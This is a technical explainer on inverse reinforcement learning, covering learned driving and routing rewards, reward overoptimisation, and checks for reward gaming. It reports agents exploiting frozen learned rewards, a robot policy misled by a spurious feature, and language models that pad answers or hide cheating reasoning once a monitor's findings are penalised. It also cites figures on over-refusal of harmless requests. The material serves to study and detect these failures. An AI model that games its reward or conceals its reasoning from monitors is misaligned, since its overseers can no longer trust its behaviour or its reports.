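With the same k, γ and ε, and δ = 0.05, the formula's first factor is 20/0.01 = 2,000 and its second is the logarithm of 400, or 5.99, so it gives about 12,000 demonstrations. Rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 10, so ε = 1 allows an error of up to a tenth of that maximum. Halving ε quadruples the number of demonstrations. With the highway simulator's fifteen features and the same relative tolerance, the formula gives about 19,000.

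Abbeel and Ng taught each driving style with one two-minute demonstration. The theorem does not guarantee that one demonstration is enough. Its bound of 12,000 demonstrations covers the worst case, so many fewer may be enough in practice.

Neither formula includes the number of states, so a highway with a billion possible arrangements of traffic needs no more demonstrations than one with a hundred, as long as the features are the same. This is the method's main advantage over memorising what the expert did in each state.

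### The original experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its moves sent it in a random direction instead. The expert was an optimal policy for the hidden reward.

The experiment compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either to take the expert's most frequent action there or to choose actions at random in the same proportions as the expert. Apprenticeship learning performed close to the expert after a few trajectories. The first copying method needed far more, and the two regional methods never reached that level because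 one rule per region is too crude.

The test favored apprenticeship learning in several ways. The true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm had a perfect model of the dynamics. The copying methods were basic even for 2004. The reported score came from the best policy in the collection, which nobody could identify without knowing the true reward.

The driving test had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng compared feature expectations. They ran 30 passes of the loop for each style and selected a policy by inspection. The figures below show their estimates of the share of time spent in collision, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the selected policy.

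| Driving style | Expert in collision | Learned policy in collision | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaves the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returns to the road to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignores other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.009 |

The learned policies match the demonstrators' collision rates well, but other features less closely. The nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent. Because a person chose each policy after watching it, the results show that the loop produces a good imitation among its candidates, but not that it can identify that candidate without human help.

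The last row shows why the weights are a poor guide to what the expert wanted. This driver ignored other cars, so the natural weight on collisions is zero, but the learned reward makes them slightly desirable. This hardly matters in the simulator, because the middle lane has a weight of 0.81 and the car stays there regardless. The left lane has a weight of −0.28, the right lane −0.51, and each verge only about −0.01. If roadworks closed the middle lane, a car following these weights should drive on the verge rather than in either open lane. The demonstrator never left the middle lane, so nothing in the recording could have corrected this.

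### Maximum entropy: one answer among many matches

Very different behaviour can have the same feature expectations, as with the car that spends one trip in ten on the verge. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, describe a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles on that trip.

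The same researchers proposed a remedy in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Among all the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. If the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has the form

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

where τ is a path, f(τ) is the sum of the features along it, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

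This changes the behavioural model. The expert no longer has to be optimal, and only has to choose better paths more often. To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the recorded paths by following the gradient

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

which is the expert's average feature counts minus the model's. Suppose two routes lead to the same place, one of them over a bridge, and drivers take the bridge on 70 trips out of 100. With a weight of zero the model predicts 50 bridge trips, so the gradient is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the weight rises. It settles at log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where the model also predicts 70. If drivers were perfectly optimal, the only explanation for a mixture of routes would be that both are equally good, and the weight would have to be zero. The maximum entropy model reads the split as a measure of how strong the preference is.

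Listing every path through a city is impossible, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to reach it. It then works forwards from the start to compute the expected number of visits to each road. With deterministic dynamics the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. With random dynamics the exact calculation is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for choosing a route but less so for steering through traffic.

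"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. It described the road network's more than 300,000 segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403, given the start and destination.

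A model that always chose the fastest road matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's route on 43.1 per cent of trips. Maximum margin planning, which builds on Abbeel and Ng's step 2, scored 46.6 per cent. It tolerates some violations of the margin so that an imperfect expert does not force the weights to zero, as Gammelli and colleagues explain. Maximum entropy IRL scored 53.0 per cent, a clear improvement achieved with 22 features and fewer than 2,000 training trips, but it still matched less than 90 per cent of the route on nearly half the trips. The test trips came from the same drivers and city as the training trips, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the weights transfer to other drivers or cities.

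### Adversarial imitation: a match without features

The methods so far depend on someone choosing good features. Ho and Ermon (2016) show in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that if no reward formed as a weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behaviour, a policy can do as well as the expert on every such reward and still act differently.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) drops the features and compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under any reward. Matching the measures exactly is impractical in a large environment, because most combinations of state and action never occur in the recording, and an exact match would forbid all of them merely for lack of data.

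GAIL aims for an approximate match, which it measures with a second neural network, the discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner rather than the expert. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner does, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. If the learner visits it three times as often as the expert does, the output is 0.75 and the reward is only 0.29. The learner therefore shifts towards pairs that the expert visits more often than it does.

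Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks against behaviour cloning and two apprenticeship learning algorithms that use weighted features. The experts were policies they had trained on each task's true reward. GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance in almost every case. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning stayed below 60 per cent. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the two feature-based algorithms did worse than acting at random. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching with an arm.

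GAIL reduces only the number of demonstrations needed. It still required about as much practice in the simulator as training the experts on the true reward.

GAIL also leaves no reward to reuse. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator can't tell them apart and outputs 0.5 for both, as *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out. The reward is then 0.69 for everything either of them does, which doesn't help train a new policy. Earlier in training, the reward reflects the remaining gap between one particular learner and the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) treats GAIL's rewards as a means of matching the expert that might not correspond to any true reward.

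GAIL's user therefore can't retrain on a learned reward when the dynamics change. If the road ices over, the user has only a policy for dry roads and a discriminator that provides no useful signal for training a new one. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents a variant designed to recover a reward that still works after such changes. If the car, road and task will stay the same, this limitation matters little, and GAIL has the advantage of not needing hand-picked features.

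### A reward for every road: Google Maps

The Google Maps system that Rawat and Rust call the largest published application descends from maximum entropy IRL. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works and where its gains come from.

The states are 200 million road segments, and the demonstrations are trips that users made with navigation switched on. The baseline is the predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Each reward is scored by how often its best route exactly matches the one the user took. The learned reward raised the worldwide match rate for car trips from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent, which the researchers measured in nine test cities because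 worldwide data were not available.

These figures measure agreement with drivers, which may not mean the routes are better. Some drivers were presumably following the app's own suggestions, so the demonstrations partly reflect the old reward.

Barnes and colleagues learned a reward rather than a policy because the destination changes with every request. A policy would need a separate rule for each pair of current road and destination, whereas one reward works for all destinations. Google can compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and run an ordinary shortest-path search when a user asks for directions. This is an example of the transferability that Abbeel and Ng hoped for, although here the reward transfers to new destinations on the same roads.

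The researchers also tried simpler rewards in the nine cities. The table shows the results for cars and the parameter counts of the worldwide versions.

| Reward | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Learned weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Learned neural network on features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
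| Learned separate value for every segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus segment values | 360 million | 50.3% |

More than half of the improvement over the hand-tuned reward requires a separate value for every road segment. These values can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, a road was marked as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the system learned from drivers to use the road. But these values don't help on roads that nobody has driven. Only the part of the reward that depends on features can generalise to those roads, and that part alone produced the 3.6-point gain in the fourth row.

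The choice of algorithm made much less difference than the choice of reward. Maximum entropy IRL with the largest reward scored 50.1 per cent, against 50.3 for the researchers' new algorithm, which trained 70 per cent faster. The new algorithm assumes that drivers weigh up all routes for the next ten steps or so and take the best route after that. An engineer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on features and data than on comparing algorithms.

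### What the designer still has to supply

The Google team chose the features, which include travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. They started training from the hand-tuned reward, so the learned reward is a correction to the one engineers wrote. They also removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length.

Omitting a feature harms a learned reward in the same way as a hand-written one. If no feature records the distance to pedestrians, the learner can't give that distance a weight, however many careful drivers it observes. In Abbeel and Ng's loop, this problem can be noticed when the margin has fallen below ε but the mixture still drives in a way the expert never would. The features match, so they must be missing something. If the margin stays well above ε, either the reinforcement learning step isn't finding good policies or the learner cannot reach the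 expert's feature expectations, perhaps because there are too few recordings or because the expert's vehicle can do things that the learner's cannot.

The designer also decides who counts as an expert. The highway algorithm copied whichever driver it was shown, nasty or nice. In route planning, the choice is difficult because competent drivers disagree. In a survey for *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 21 students chose among seven routes between the same two places, and no route got more than eight votes under any conditions. Fifteen changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. A reward inferred from such drivers' pooled choices describes an average driver, who may not resemble any of them.

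Finally, the loop needs an environment in which to run each new policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, consider this access essential because it lets the learner compare its behaviour with the expert's. For a language model, the dynamics are trivial because each action just adds to the text. The hard part is getting demonstrations. People find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers usually infer the reward from these choices. Sun and van der Schaar count this as IRL too.

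Driving in traffic is harder to simulate because the simulator has to model the other drivers. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, a policy can match the expert's collision rate in the simulator while cutting in far more often than real drivers would tolerate.

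## How to check whether the learned reward is being gamed

A learned reward is fitted to data from the states that the expert and the earlier policies visited. In other states it extrapolates, and will sometimes be wrong. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest reward, so it tends to lead the policy to states where the reward is wrongly high. Learning the reward therefore does not end reward hacking, although the apprenticeship learning loop provides a defence that a hand-written reward lacks.

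### Noise and extrapolation

Two kinds of error in a learned reward behave very differently under optimisation, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain. One is noise. Suppose the learned score of each option is its true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. An option with learned score x then has an average true value of

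x · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score overstates the option's value, but a higher score still means a better option, so optimising harder does no harm.

Extrapolating the learned reward beyond the data is more dangerous. Suppose a driver keeps gaps of 20 to 60 metres, with longer gaps in the more careful stretches of the recording. A reward with a positive weight on the gap fits this data well. But it also implies that a gap of 400 metres is far better than one of 60, so the best policy under this reward is to drop far behind all other traffic. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length in language models. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a policy trained on the learned reward may write answers much longer than any in the data, with quality falling while the score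 keeps rising.

### What refitting catches

Abbeel and Ng's loop corrects some of these errors automatically because it refits the reward after every policy. On the invented road in the previous section, the car that drove only on the verge scored 1 on the reward it was trained on, while the expert scored 0.1, so the next pass had to discard that reward.

Maximum entropy IRL does the same through its gradient. If the expert's average gap is 40 metres and the model's is 400, the gradient for the weight on the gap is 40 − 400 = −360, so the weight falls. In GAIL, the discriminator learns to recognise whatever the learner does more often than the expert, and the reward for that behaviour drops.

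This defence works only after some policy has found the exploit. It also protects the policies rather than the final reward, which has only been shown to score the expert above the policies trained so far. If an engineer freezes that reward and trains a new agent on it, the agent may reach states that no earlier policy visited, where nothing will correct the reward.

Refitting also fails when something that matters is missing from the features, the case in which Abbeel and Ng speak of graceful degradation. If the missing part of the reward is never larger than u_max per step in either direction, a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's satisfies

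|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ ε + 2u_max / (1 − γ)

More passes and more demonstrations reduce ε but leave the second term alone, because no reward in the loop can express the missing part.

For example, if no feature records cyclists, a learner that always passes close to them could still match the features of an expert who keeps clear, and the loop would show a perfect match. If passing close also saves time, and the reward includes time, reinforcement learning will train the policy to pass close.

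### Frozen rewards in Atari games

The clearest experiment on freezing the learned reward is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first copied an expert's recorded games. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward that predicted the annotator's choices. Some set-ups added comparisons that automatically ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent's early play. Training alternated between improving the agent and collecting new comparisons, up to a total of 6,800. In most runs the annotator was a program that knew the real score, so the researchers could check the learned reward against it.

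They then took the reward from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward was refitted during training, even though a finished reward ought to make the task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes that raised its learned reward dramatically while its game score collapsed.

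When the learned reward is refitted during training, the annotator sees an exploit as soon as it becomes common and marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the learned reward was frozen. Even with refitting, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the annotations contained errors.

These rewards came mainly from preferences, but the result should carry over to IRL, because an agent trained on a frozen reward is just as free to explore its errors wherever the reward came from. Refitting takes less human effort in IRL, since the algorithm assumes the expert is better than the learner and needs no new human judgments. That assumption does harm when the learner's behaviour is actually better. In Breakout, the expert's recordings lacked the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall, and the automatic comparisons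 made the agents worse.

### How much optimisation a frozen reward can take

Gao and colleagues measured the decline by using a language model with 6 billion parameters, trained to score answers, in place of a human judge. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned a proxy reward from the labels. The researchers then optimised policies against the frozen proxy and tracked the large model's "gold" score.

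They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer is under the new policy than under the old one, and average it over the new policy's answers. The simplest way of optimising is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed

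d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy goes wrong. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps climbing past the peak, so an engineer who watches only that score won't see the decline. The best-of-n formula came from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000.

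Larger reward models and more data both made the proxy more robust. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters passed its peak gold score at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, unlike Pan and colleagues' agents, where larger ones did more damage. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

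The formula also gives an estimate of what refitting is worth. If the engineer splits the distance d into k equal stages and refits the reward before each one, the total gain is k times the gain at distance d/k:

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues derived this but didn't test it. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same after every refit, and they expect the result to fail beyond some number of stages.

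Some newer methods train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

How far the policy can safely go also depends on the amount of data. In a model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the gain in true reward is at most

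σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward among answers, and p the share of all answers that are candidates for a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normally distributed values lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the average. With M = 300,000 and an assumed p of 0.01, the data term is 8.7, so increasing K beyond 8.7 cannot raise the limit. Doubling the data raises that threshold by only 0.7. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge, curves of this shape had an R² of 97 to 99 per cent.

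All these curves describe rewards learned from preferences. We can't infer anything about a driving reward from their constants, but a similar rise and fall is likely for any frozen reward fitted to limited data.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Testing a learned reward on data held back from training can reveal little about whether it is being gamed. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on that reward and another on the true reward.

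| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-back comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot almost always approaches the patient's mouth from the front. There, the signed and absolute distances between spoon and mouth fall together, and the learned reward used the signed distance. Unlike the absolute distance, which is smallest at the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling beyond it, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

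Reinforcement learning itself had worked in these tasks. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4 on it. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, improved the policies drastically. Across the experiments, accuracy on held-back data was a poor guide to the quality of the policy, and raising it sometimes made the policy worse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mismatch for rewards that score language models' reasoning.

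Tien and colleagues also used preferences, but demonstrations would contain the same coincidence. It might even be stronger in demonstrations, because skilled carers rarely overshoot, while the comparisons included clumsy attempts. Refitting the reward could correct it once a policy had taken the spoon behind the head, since the expert never does that.

A reward that favours the wrong behaviour can also affect a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to use goblins and gremlins so often in metaphors. The company had trained them with a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate elsewhere. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and those with creatures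 received a higher personality reward in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited.

The habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too. The habit was harmless, but the way it spread is a concern for anyone who uses a model's outputs as demonstrations, because the new model can copy whatever the first one learned from a faulty reward.

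### Learning a reward from expert answers

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, so its errors can compound. A deployed language model continues its own text, and an early mistake can put it in a context that never appears in the expert's answers. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the model writes its own answers during training. A critic learns to distinguish them from the expert's, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce answers that the critic classifies as the expert's.

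Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) found in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL could keep a model's answers more varied than ordinary fine-tuning does while maintaining task performance. Later work applies IRL to reasoning, where expert solutions are often easier to find than an automatic way to check answers.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic compares two answers to the same question and picks the expert's or calls a tie. It gets a reward for being right, and the policy gets one when the critic picks its answer as the expert's. An earlier version, in which the critic judged one answer at a time, was unstable. As the policy approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, and its rewards became mostly noise. GAIL's discriminator has the same problem.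 Comparing answers in pairs and allowing ties made training stable.

The critic also continues to train on stored past answers so that it can still recognise them. Abbeel and Ng take the same precaution when they compare the expert with every earlier policy. This should stop the policy from returning to an earlier way of gaming the reward.

The method beat the best alternatives that use no answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points on general mathematics. On the puzzle, it performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with a real checker. It also raised the win rate against expert poems by 19.1 points. The poetry result is weaker evidence because the judge was another language model, GPT-5, which may miss some of the same flaws as the critic.

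A critic trained only to separate the expert's text from the model's can do so by style, and the policy then earns reward for sounding like an expert. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their training data to prevent this. They added the model's solutions to the good examples when the final answer matched the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors to the bad examples. Both groups then contain both styles, so style is a much less useful clue.

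Their method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.1 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 85.8 per cent after IRL with a critic that scored only the end of each solution. When the critic scored every token (a word or part of a word), the same model scored 38.4 per cent. Gaming may have caused the lower score, since Liu and colleagues warn that step-by-step rewards can lead to severe reward hacking. But Fanconi and colleagues describe such rewards more generally as harder to optimise.

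The method needs no external checker, but it needs final answers that a program can compare, so it would be hard to apply to poetry. If the expert's answers are correct, matching them is nearly the same as having a checker.

### Checks during and after training

The most direct check is to plot the learned reward alongside an independent measure of success during training. In a game, this measure can be the score. For driving, people can rate a sample of trips from each checkpoint without knowing which policy drove them. If the learned reward keeps rising while the independent measure falls, the engineer should return to the checkpoint where that measure peaked, then refit the reward on the later policies' trips.

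Ibarz and colleagues also plotted the learned reward against the true one over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agree, the points lie on a straight line. In the game Q\*bert, the reward learned from human annotators missed small differences over short stretches but matched the score well over long ones. Checking only short clips would therefore have led an engineer to reject a usable reward.

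The independent measure has to stay out of training. Rogero writes that developers can detect some cheating by monitoring a language model's written reasoning, but that if they also penalise the model during training for what the monitor finds, it may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

When there is no independent measure, or it is too expensive to collect often, the demonstrations still provide a useful comparison. IRL usually assumes that the expert is close to optimal, so a policy that scores far above the expert on the learned reward is suspicious. The policy may really be better than the expert, as Ibarz and colleagues' agents were in Pong and Enduro, or it may have found a loophole, so someone should watch it to find out which.

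A random sample can miss an exploit that the policy has only begun to use, so it is better to watch the highest-scoring trajectories, where the exploit will show up first. For text, an engineer can compare answers to the same prompt that differ in one suspicious respect, as OpenAI did with the goblins. This works only if the engineer already suspects something, and OpenAI did only because a researcher had noticed the creatures and asked for them to be included in a check.

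The most important check before reusing the reward is to repeat Ibarz and colleagues' experiment by freezing the reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. The run should be at least as long as the planned one and use an algorithm at least as strong. If the new policy matches the old one on the learned reward but does much worse on the independent measure, the reward is not safe to reuse. Passing the test shows only that this algorithm found no loophole in this environment. A new environment can also expose differences between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

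### Rewards written as code

These checks all treat the reward as a black box. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write the reward as a Python program that people can read. The language model drafts several programs from expert and random trajectories, then repeatedly revises them using the states they score wrongly and keeps the best one. GRACE can also refit the reward, as the other methods do, by training a policy on that program and treating the policy's trajectories as bad examples in the next round of revisions.

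A readable reward would make some errors easy to spot. In the feeding task, for example, a reader could see whether the program takes the absolute value of the distance. But Sapora and colleagues' experiments measure how well the policies perform, not how reliably people find loopholes by reading the code.

On BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. A policy trained on GRACE's reward for a mixture of tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for GAIL and 95 per cent for training on the true reward. On one new task, opening a matching door, the success rate was 35 per cent with GRACE's reward and 79 per cent with the true reward. GRACE's rewards had separated expert states from bad ones perfectly on held-out data in every BabyAI task, which is another reason not to rely on that test. Sapora and colleagues found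 that a correct reward sometimes gave the learner too little guidance along the way.

The approach also works less well when states contain many numbers. On a simulated humanoid, GRACE's policies scored about 5,800 to 5,900, and GAIL's scored about 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. States made of pixels would be harder still, so readable rewards are most practical for tasks that a few meaningful quantities can describe.

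### Using IRL to diagnose a hacked model

If a developer suspects that a language model has learned to game its reward, they can also use IRL to investigate, with the model's own behaviour as the demonstrations. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collect answers to the same prompts from a model before and after reinforcement learning. They then fit a reward that picks out the trained model's answer from among several by the original model. This reward estimates what the training actually encouraged, and fitting it doesn't require access to the reward the developer used.

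To test the estimate, they trained models on five known rewards and tried to recover each one. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new policies from scratch on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 rated the new policy's answers above the original's in 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference.

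The next step is to split the recovered reward into thousands of small components and look for those that contribute an unusually large amount to the reward for answers already known to be hacks. In one test, where the model had learned to pad its answers, the suspicious components corresponded to habits such as restating the same point and adding needless caveats. Beigi and colleagues used these components to detect hacked answers in three kinds of case. Their detection score ranked a hacked answer above an honest one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the original proxy reward.

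Retraining the model with a penalty on the suspicious components reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.41. In a separate test on an overcautious model, this method cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent without reducing appropriate refusals.

The diagnosis needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so somebody must already know what the hack looks like. It would have helped OpenAI with the goblins once the company had noticed them. For an exploit nobody has noticed, the developer still has to find the first examples by watching the model's behavior.

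## How to find what the demonstrations leave undecided

Two rewards can explain the same recordings equally well and still lead to different policies on a new road. Identifiability is the extent to which behaviour determines the reward behind it. Weak identifiability is the main difficulty for an engineer who wants to reuse the reward, and collecting more demonstrations of the same kind often doesn't help. It matters little if the engineer only wants to match the expert under the original conditions, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds whichever reward the algorithm finds.

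### Which rewards fit the expert

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper gives an exact test for small problems in which the reward depends only on the state. Write the rewards of all the states as a column of numbers R. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the expert's policy π, and P_a the table when it takes action a everywhere. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, V = R + γP_πV, so

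V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if no action ever leads to better states, on average, than the expert's own choice does. That means P_πV ≥ P_aV, or

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Suppose a car can choose at each step between the road and the verge, and the expert always chooses the road. The condition then reduces to R(road) ≥ R(verge). Rewards of 1 for the road and 0 for the verge satisfy it, and so do 5 and −100. R = 0 in every state satisfies the general condition in any problem, because its left-hand side is then zero whatever the dynamics are.

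Potential-based shaping, the fix for the boat race, produces still more rewards that fit the demonstrations. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, which changes every policy's total by the same amount. An IRL algorithm therefore can't distinguish a driver who enjoys getting closer to home from one who only enjoys arriving.

Assuming a noisily optimal expert narrows the set of rewards but leaves a lot open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the policy, much as in maximum entropy IRL. Every reward that fits such an expert has the form

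R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. The first term comes from the observed behaviour and the rest is shaping. A maze with 49 cells and five actions has 245 rewards, one for each combination. The expert's policy supplies 196 independent numbers, so 49 remain free even after infinitely many demonstrations. This model does at least exclude the zero reward, unless the expert acts at random.

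### A puddle that nobody demonstrated

A reward with only a few features leaves less room for shaping, but the demonstrations may still tell us nothing about one of its weights. For example, a delivery robot's reward might have three features: the shares of time it spends on road, on grass and in puddles. The training map has no puddles. The expert's shares are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the first policy's are (0.4, 0.6, 0), so the projection method sets the weights to the difference, w = (0.5, −0.5, 0). If the expert is optimal, the best policy for these weights has the same shares as the expert, so the algorithm stops. More rounds would leave the puddle weight at 0, because every policy on this map spends no time in puddles.

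The robot then moves to a map where it has to cross either four cells of grass or four cells of puddle. The learned reward is −2 for the grass and 0 for the puddle, so the robot crosses the puddle. If the true weights are (0.05, −0.05, −0.9), the true reward for that crossing is −3.6, compared with −0.2 for the grass. The engineer could not have detected the error on the training map, because the learned and true weights rank every policy there in the same order.

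Giving puddles a weight of zero ranks them above grass here, so zero is not a neutral default. Maximum entropy IRL has the same problem. Its gradient for the puddle weight is 0 − 0, so the weight stays wherever the engineer started it. With a neural network, the result is harder to predict. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) warns that a reward trained on demonstrations of packing a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to modelling clay, even if the person wanted to pack art supplies in general.

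Demonstrations can also leave unclear which of the features they show matter. In another of Amin and colleagues' examples, a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. Both "avoid laptops" and "keep liquids away from electronics" fit this demonstration, but only the second rules out carrying a glass of water past a phone. Their method has a language model guess the intent and then match each new object to a familiar one that plays the same role. It beat matching by appearance or name on four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects. The language model fills in the intent from its general knowledge, so the engineer still has to check whether the guess is right.

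For a weighted sum of features, finding the gaps is a matter of linear algebra. The engineer collects the differences μ_E − μ(π) for every policy the loop has trained, plus a few random ones, and looks for directions v with

v · (μ_E − μ(π)) = 0 for all of them.

Adding any multiple of v to the weights leaves the fit unchanged. One such direction changes only the puddle weight. If every road on the map is asphalt, another raises the weight on "asphalt" and lowers the weight on "road" by the same amount.

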